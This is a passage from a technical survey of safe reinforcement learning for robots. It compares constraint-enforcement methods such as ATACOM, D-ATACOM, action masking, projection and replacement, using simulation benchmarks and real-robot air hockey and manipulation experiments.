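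Both bounds hold with high probability and omit constants and logarithmic factors. The relaxed bound matches the minimum for learning without any constraint, so a constraint that may be slightly exceeded adds almost nothing to the number of episodes. Strict feasibility requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes. For 500 state–action pairs, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the relaxed bound is 50 million episodes and the strict bound is 20 billion.

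Neither guarantee covers the individual training episodes. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs so that the agent tries policies it is unsure about. In the strict version it compensates by aiming for a slightly lower limit. It measures violation as

max(0, sum over all episodes of (C(πₖ) − d)),

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. An episode below the limit can therefore cancel out one above it.

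The algorithm returns a mixture of all the training policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it. Suppose the limit is 1, and half the training policies have an expected cost of 1.4 and the other half 0.6. The mixture's expected cost is 1, so it satisfies the constraint, even though half of its runs follow a policy that doesn't. "Zero violation" in the strict result is therefore even weaker than in the results of Kitamura and colleagues, where a known safe policy lets every policy the agent runs meet the limit.

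### Learning a constraint for ATACOM

A robot's designer often has a good model of the robot but no formula for the dangers around it. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends ATACOM to this situation. The extended method, D-ATACOM (distributional ATACOM), keeps the known dynamics but learns the constraint from the violations the robot measures as it moves.

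The agent doesn't learn only where the constraint function k(s) is positive, because that would leave out stopping distances. It learns a feasibility value function,

V(s) = E[max(k(s₀), 0) + γ max(k(s₁), 0) + γ² max(k(s₂), 0) + …],

where s₀ = s and the later states follow from the current policy. V(s) is zero only if the policy never violates the constraint from s onwards. If the wall at 10 m is just a painted line that the accelerating cart should not cross, V is positive at 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s, and the agent can learn this from experience without a formula for the stopping distance. ATACOM then uses the learned function as its constraint.

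A neural network's estimate of V may be wrong, so the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The method then constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10% of a normal distribution, the condition is

mean + 1.75 × standard deviation ≤ δ.

If the mean is 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives about 0.14, and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.45. The robot therefore avoids states about which little is known, as well as those known to be dangerous.

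Ideally the threshold δ would be zero, but the network's mean is always slightly positive, and a limit that strict would also stop the robot from exploring. After each episode, the algorithm lowers δ if the actual cost exceeded a budget and raises it if the cost was below the budget. With such a budget, the designer has to accept some violations during learning.

Learning the constraint causes two further problems. First, as the robot gets safer, its memory of recent experience contains fewer violations, and the network could lose its ability to recognise them. D-ATACOM therefore stores unsafe experiences separately and includes some in every training batch. Second, ATACOM's mapping changes whenever the constraint does, so the same policy output can produce different movements at different times. A critic that rated these outputs would soon be out of date. D-ATACOM's critic rates the executed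 action instead, and the gradient reaches the policy through the mapping.

In simulated tests, Günster and colleagues found that D-ATACOM was safer during training than competing methods and performed as well or better at the end. Its caution slowed learning when the best policy stayed within the constraints anyway, but it learned faster and more safely when the reward encouraged violations. D-ATACOM does not guarantee zero violations, because ATACOM's theorem assumes the constraint is correct, and early estimates of it are bound to be poor.

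The study that introduced ATACOM-DC also tried it with learned constraints. On the flat air hockey game with velocity control, Magliano and colleagues found that D-ATACOM learned faster with directional constraints than without them, and about as safely. With acceleration control, the constraints had no clear effect.

Magliano and colleagues then tested whether the feasibility value function is necessary. They reasoned that a velocity-controlled arm can stop at any moment, so it's enough to learn k(s). This is easier because the robot measures k(s) directly, whereas learning V relies on the network's own estimates for later states. At first the simpler version performed about as well but caused more violations. They later held δ constant instead of letting the algorithm adjust it, and removed the warm-up phase, in which the robot collects data without constraints. With these changes, the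 simpler version learned faster and more safely than every other version they tested.

They attribute the gain in safety mostly to the shorter unconstrained phase, so the result only partly supports learning constraints directly. It suggests that some violations in earlier experiments came from the warm-up and could have been avoided. The finding doesn't apply to machines with inertia, which can't stop immediately.

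## How do the methods compare in simulation and on robots?

Most experiments have compared a method with its close relatives or with an unprotected learner, and each used its own tasks and definition of safety. Whole families of methods are easier to compare when they all protect the same machine with the same safe set. Krasowski and colleagues made the first such comparison of replacement, projection and masking in 2023.

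### One safe set, three ways to use it

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They computed a control invariant set for each task and gave it to all three methods. Replacement used a random safe action, and masking rescaled each component of the action to its safe range. They trained agents with TD3, SAC, DQN (a form of Q-learning with a neural network), and continuous and discrete versions of PPO, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

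None of the protected agents violated a constraint, whereas the unprotected agents did, even after their learning had levelled off. The theory predicts the protected agents' safety because the simulated disturbances stayed within the bounds used to compute the safe set, so how well the agents learned is more informative. On the quadrotor, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over the five algorithms. It also corrected the agent less often than projection did.

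A random safe action works better than the nearest one because it tends to leave more safe actions at the next step. Suppose the velocity-controlled cart is at 9.95 m and proposes 1 m/s. Projection executes 0.5 m/s, which takes the cart to the wall, where it can only stand still or retreat. Replacement draws a velocity between −1 and 0.5 m/s, which averages −0.25 m/s. On average, the cart ends up at 9.925 m, where any velocity up to 0.75 m/s is safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting actions to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row made this worse.

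Moving away from the edge also helps with balancing. Markgraf and colleagues, who used similar tasks, point out that the invariant set surrounds the balance point, so safety and performance largely coincide. If the cart's goal were at 9.97 m, random replacement would keep pushing the cart away from it. Action aliasing is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, since random replacement also treats all unsafe proposals alike.

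The results also depended on what the learning algorithm recorded after a correction. When it stored the proposed action with the ordinary reward, projection did much worse than replacement. Subtracting a constant penalty from the reward for each correction gave the best results with both methods, and the agents then earned more than the average unprotected agent. However, that average includes some slow learners, since TD3 converged much faster than the other four algorithms. Storing the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because the policy would rarely have chosen the random substitute, and the harm was greatest with PPO.

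Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the mask's restriction to safe sets that are close to a box with sides parallel to the axes. They had proposed this continuous mask themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favour replacement. They also advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, because small numerical errors sometimes left their optimisation problem without a solution.

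Krasowski and colleagues tested only two balancing tasks with few state variables in their benchmark, and they say that stronger claims would need further research. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites it for the view that replacement performs best. Markgraf and colleagues later compared only versions of projection, so their work doesn't settle whether replacement is better. It does show that penalties and the type of task can change the ranking even within one family, so a comparison with unrepaired projection is weak evidence of how well projection can perform.

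### Better masks against random replacement

A year after the benchmark, Stolz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on it, compared the ray, generator and distributional masks, which don't need a box, with plain PPO and random replacement. In the first of four tasks, a point robot had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. In the next two, a quadrotor had to hold a position, one moving in a plane and the other in three dimensions. In the fourth, a simulated two-legged walker had a limit on the combined output of its six motors.

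The table shows the mean return of the trained policies over ten training runs per method (higher is better). The second column gives the average share of the full action range that the safe set (or, for the walker, the power limit) allowed.

| Task | Share allowed | Plain PPO | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
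| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

On the two quadrotors, replacement did about as well as the masks. The differences between the methods were no larger than the variation between runs, which fits the earlier finding that replacement works well for balancing. On the point robot and the walker, the masks did much better.

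The point robot's best route passes close to the obstacle, where a random safe action is a poor substitute for a carefully chosen one. The agent with action replacement often reached the goal during training, but it did so in none of the ten plotted test runs. The researchers attribute the difference to switching off the policy's own randomness for testing. A policy that has relied on random draws to get past an obstacle may get stuck without them.

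Plain PPO scored 1 on the walker because any action over the power limit ended the run, and more than 92% of possible actions were over it, so the agent had little chance to walk. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, PPO averaged 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions would have been within the limit. The ray mask reached about 89% of that return without ever exceeding the limit. This comparison is a better measure of how much the limit reduces the return than the comparison with plain PPO's score of 1.

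The masks themselves are harder to rank. On the walker, the gap between the ray and generator masks was smaller than the standard deviation of either. The gap also depended on how the safe set was described. In early tests with a cruder description of 12 generators instead of 36, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

Random replacement took longer to train than the generator mask and less time than the ray mask on all four tasks. Replacement is therefore not always faster than masking, because drawing a random safe action requires computing the whole safe set, while a failsafe controller would need only one safe action. On the point robot, the masked agents needed fewer steps to learn than plain PPO, but each run took far longer. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that in a simulator, computing a tight safe set may take more time than it saves. Reducing the number of steps matters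 more on a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear.

### ATACOM against other safety filters

ATACOM's developers have compared it mainly with filters that use the same constraint formulas. In earlier work, Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated TIAGo, a mobile robot with arms. In two tasks, the robot had to reach a target near a table or inside a shelf without breaking any of 34 constraints on collisions and joint positions. In a third, it had to drive across a room while a second robot moved around and made no attempt to avoid it.

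Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with SAC without protection and SAC with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. They gave the safety layer the same constraint functions as ATACOM, since learning them would have been very hard. They also tested a simple controller that heads straight for the target, with and without ATACOM. They tuned the learning rates for each task and ran 25 seeds over 2 million training steps.

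SAC with ATACOM performed best in the reaching tasks. In the navigation task, it ended closer to the goal and had far fewer collisions than the other learning methods. The safety layer did much worse in navigation than in reaching. Liu and colleagues explain that the layer corrects an action only when the action would break a constraint, so with a moving obstacle it needs a wider margin, which restricts the robot. The large number of constraints may also have hurt its performance, because it corrects for only one at a time.

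The simple controller with ATACOM did better than the learned policy in the navigation task, where the obstacle soon moved out of the way. Near the table and the shelf, the simple controller got stuck between obstacles and joint limits. Learning was therefore most useful where the robot had to find a way around obstacles that did not move.

In a fourth task, the simulated TIAGo had to deliver a cup of water while a person moved around the same table. With ATACOM, there were about nine collisions per training run, with a standard deviation of eight. This is few for 2 million steps, but it would still matter if the person were real.

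Liu and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the theory, testing ATACOM against CBF-QP, the control barrier function filter that solves a quadratic programme at every step. A simulated Crazyflie 2, a small quadrotor with a 13-dimensional state and a four-dimensional action, had to follow a target moving in a figure of eight without hitting the walls. They tested CBF-QP with two solvers, one of which also provides derivatives for training the policy. They ran each test both in an ideal simulator and with random disturbances to the quadrotor's motion.

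The experiments measured the final policy's reward, the share of training episodes without a violation, and the computing time per step. ATACOM was reported to be safer than CBF-QP, to cope better with disturbances and to take less time per step, but not to earn higher reward in general.

The team that developed ATACOM ran the test. They attribute its better safety to the way it shrinks actions as the system approaches a limit, which slows the approach and leaves more room for a disturbance. The QP in the CBF filter changes an action only when it breaks the barrier condition. But lowering κ makes the CBF filter more cautious, so some of ATACOM's advantage may come from the settings. An independent comparison across a range of settings for both methods would be stronger evidence.

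The time saved was about 7 minutes in 5 hours of training, or roughly 2%, because the learning algorithm took most of the time. Avoiding the QP can save much more time when the solver is the bottleneck, as Guo and colleagues' fifteenfold speed-up shows. Training time also doesn't show whether a filter is fast enough for a robot's control loop, because that depends on the time per step.

### Learning air hockey on a real robot

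The strongest evidence that ATACOM works outside a simulator comes from a KUKA arm with seven joints that learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. Liu and colleagues wrote 21 constraints for it:

- 14 kept the joints within their upper and lower limits.
- Two kept the tool within a range of heights.
- Three kept the tool from hitting the edges of the table.
- Two kept the elbow and shoulder high enough to clear the table.

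The policy chose joint speeds, ATACOM changed them where necessary, and a low-level controller turned them into motor torques.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation first because they estimated that 3 million training steps on the real robot would take more than 100 hours, including the time to put the puck back. The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation, but the same policy scored in only 12% on the real robot. It still hit the puck hard, but small differences from the simulation in how the arm followed its commands and how the puck slid sent many shots in the wrong direction.

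Simply continuing the training would have made the policy worse, because the critic's estimates from simulation didn't match the real table. Liu and colleagues dealt with this in three stages:

1. The simulated policy played 100 episodes to collect real data.
2. They retrained the critic on these data and left the policy unchanged.
3. They resumed training both with SAC, but updated the networks only between episodes so that the computation would not delay the robot's movements.

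They also changed the critic's loss function so that occasional bad measurements had less influence. A second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt. The fine-tuning took 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours.

Every 500 episodes, they tested the policy on 100 shots. The table compares the results with those of an existing planner, which computes each shot by optimisation and does not learn.

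| Player on the real table | Shots scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Policy from simulation | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

The policy was worse after the first 500 episodes than at the start, but it improved later. With 100 shots per test, a measured rate of 71% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so luck in the tests can't explain the improvement. The learned policy also adapted to the table's uneven airflow, which made the puck drift more on one side. The planner didn't adapt. Its designers had optimised it for speed, while the agent earned most of its reward for scoring. Liu and colleagues mention other specialised air hockey systems, so beating this planner doesn't show that learning beats planning in general.

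They report that the largest constraint violation throughout the evaluation was close to zero. The supporting curve comes from the periodic tests, so it is less direct evidence about the exploratory episodes between them. However, the robot completed a full day of fast movements close to a table while its policy was changing.

In principle, ATACOM would have kept an untrained policy just as safe, but the experiment didn't test this on the real arm. An untrained policy would probably have sent the arm much more erratic commands, and Liu and colleagues warned in earlier work that the random exploration used in standard algorithms may itself strain a robot's motors. The experiment also used only one safety method on the real arm, so it shows that ATACOM can support learning on a real robot but not that it does so better than a QP or a backup policy.

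The earlier TIAGo policies also moved from simulation to a real robot, but without further learning. In 25 trials, the robot reached for two objects on a bookcase. It succeeded about 90% of the time with each object and had no collisions. In another 25 trials, it had to deliver a cup while a person looked at a phone and reached across the same table. It succeeded in 96% of them, and its closest distance to the person averaged about 18 cm. The cup held sugar instead of water, and a motion-capture system tracked the person's position.

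These are good results, but 25 trials are too few to show that the collision rate is very low. A robot that collided in 11% of trials would have about a 5% chance of completing 25 trials without a collision.

### Adding a safety layer to a robot foundation model

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that follows instructions in ordinary language and is trained on demonstrations of many tasks, often with several kinds of robot. It usually learns by imitation, so its developers hope that safe demonstrations will lead to safe behaviour. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ATACOM can make such models safer without retraining them. The test covers safety in use, not safety during exploration, but it shows whether ATACOM works with policies trained without it.

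For the first test, they fine-tuned a model called π0 on about 300 demonstrations in which a person controlled a Franka arm remotely. The arm had to pick up an object and put it in a box. There were three versions of the task:

- **Easy.** Pick up a plastic fruit without hitting the table.
- **Medium.** Pick up a tennis ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box.
- **Hard.** Pick up a named object with up to three obstacles on the table.

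The safety layer covered the arm with imaginary spheres and kept them out of boxes drawn around the obstacles. The foundation model produced actions 15 times a second, while the layer updated its mapping 60 times a second, so it could respond to the arm's movement between the model's actions.

With the layer, all of the arm's successful attempts were safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table in the easy task and knocked over obstacles in the other two. The layer raised the success rate in the easy task, because the arm lined up better with the fruit when it didn't hit the table. In the other two tasks, the success rate was slightly lower with the layer, more noticeably in the hard one. Successful attempts took 24 s with the layer and 26 s without it in the easy task, 30 s and 23 s in the medium task, and 22 s either way in the hard task.

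In the second test, Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned another model, OCTO, on 500 air hockey demonstrations from a planner. In simulation, they tested it over 500 episodes at several points in its training. OCTO alone broke the constraints badly, although the demonstrations were safe. With ATACOM, it kept to the constraints and succeeded about as often. They also ran OCTO with ATACOM on the real air hockey robot and report reasonable performance with the constraints enforced.

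These tests show that a designer can also add ATACOM after training, as long as the mapping keeps the meaning of the original actions. The results are good evidence that imitating safe demonstrations isn't enough to ensure safety and that a geometric safety layer can help with little loss in task performance.

However, the layer protects only against obstacles it has been given. Tölle and colleagues developed a way to find obstacles with several depth cameras and an image-segmentation model, but for the evaluation they drew the boxes around obstacles themselves to make sure the boxes were reliable. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to find obstacles without this help, and if it missed one, the layer would have no constraint for that obstacle.

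### Why the rankings change

These results can't be combined into one ranking, because replacement beat masking in the 2023 benchmark but lost to better masks on two of the four later tasks. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes similar disagreements. In one study of adaptive cruise control, masking learned slightly faster than projection. In another driving study, projection reached the goal more often, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. In an energy system, replacing unsafe actions with those of a failsafe controller worked better than random replacement.

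The task explains part of this. Random replacement suits a machine that should stay in the middle of its safe set, while a robot that has to pass close to an obstacle needs finer control near the edge. The size of the safe set may also matter. From their first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage over replacement when the safe set is not too small. But the walker had the smallest safe set of the four tasks, and the masks did best there by a wide margin. Its safe set was the same in every state, which may have made masking easier, but four tasks are too few to separate these influences.

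The same safety method can appear to lower performance on one task but not on another, depending on whether an unconstrained method also learns a safe policy. Magliano and colleagues compared ATACOM-DC with SAC without constraints. On the quadrotor and the flat air hockey game with acceleration control, SAC's final policy still violated the constraints, which helped it score better. On the same game with velocity control, SAC learned a safe policy by itself.

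The need to tune each learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, makes comparisons harder still. Stolz and colleagues searched for good settings with 50 trials for each masking method and task. On the point robot, the best learning rate they found for the ray mask was about 430 times the one for random replacement. If both had used the same rate, at least one would probably have learned badly. Markgraf and colleagues instead tuned each algorithm without a safety filter and kept those settings for every version of projection. This prevents one version from getting more tuning than another, but the settings may suit some versions better than others.

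Neither approach is easy to use on a real robot. If each trial took as long as the air hockey fine-tuning, 50 trials would take 50 days on the robot, and the agent would have to be safe in every trial, including those with bad settings.
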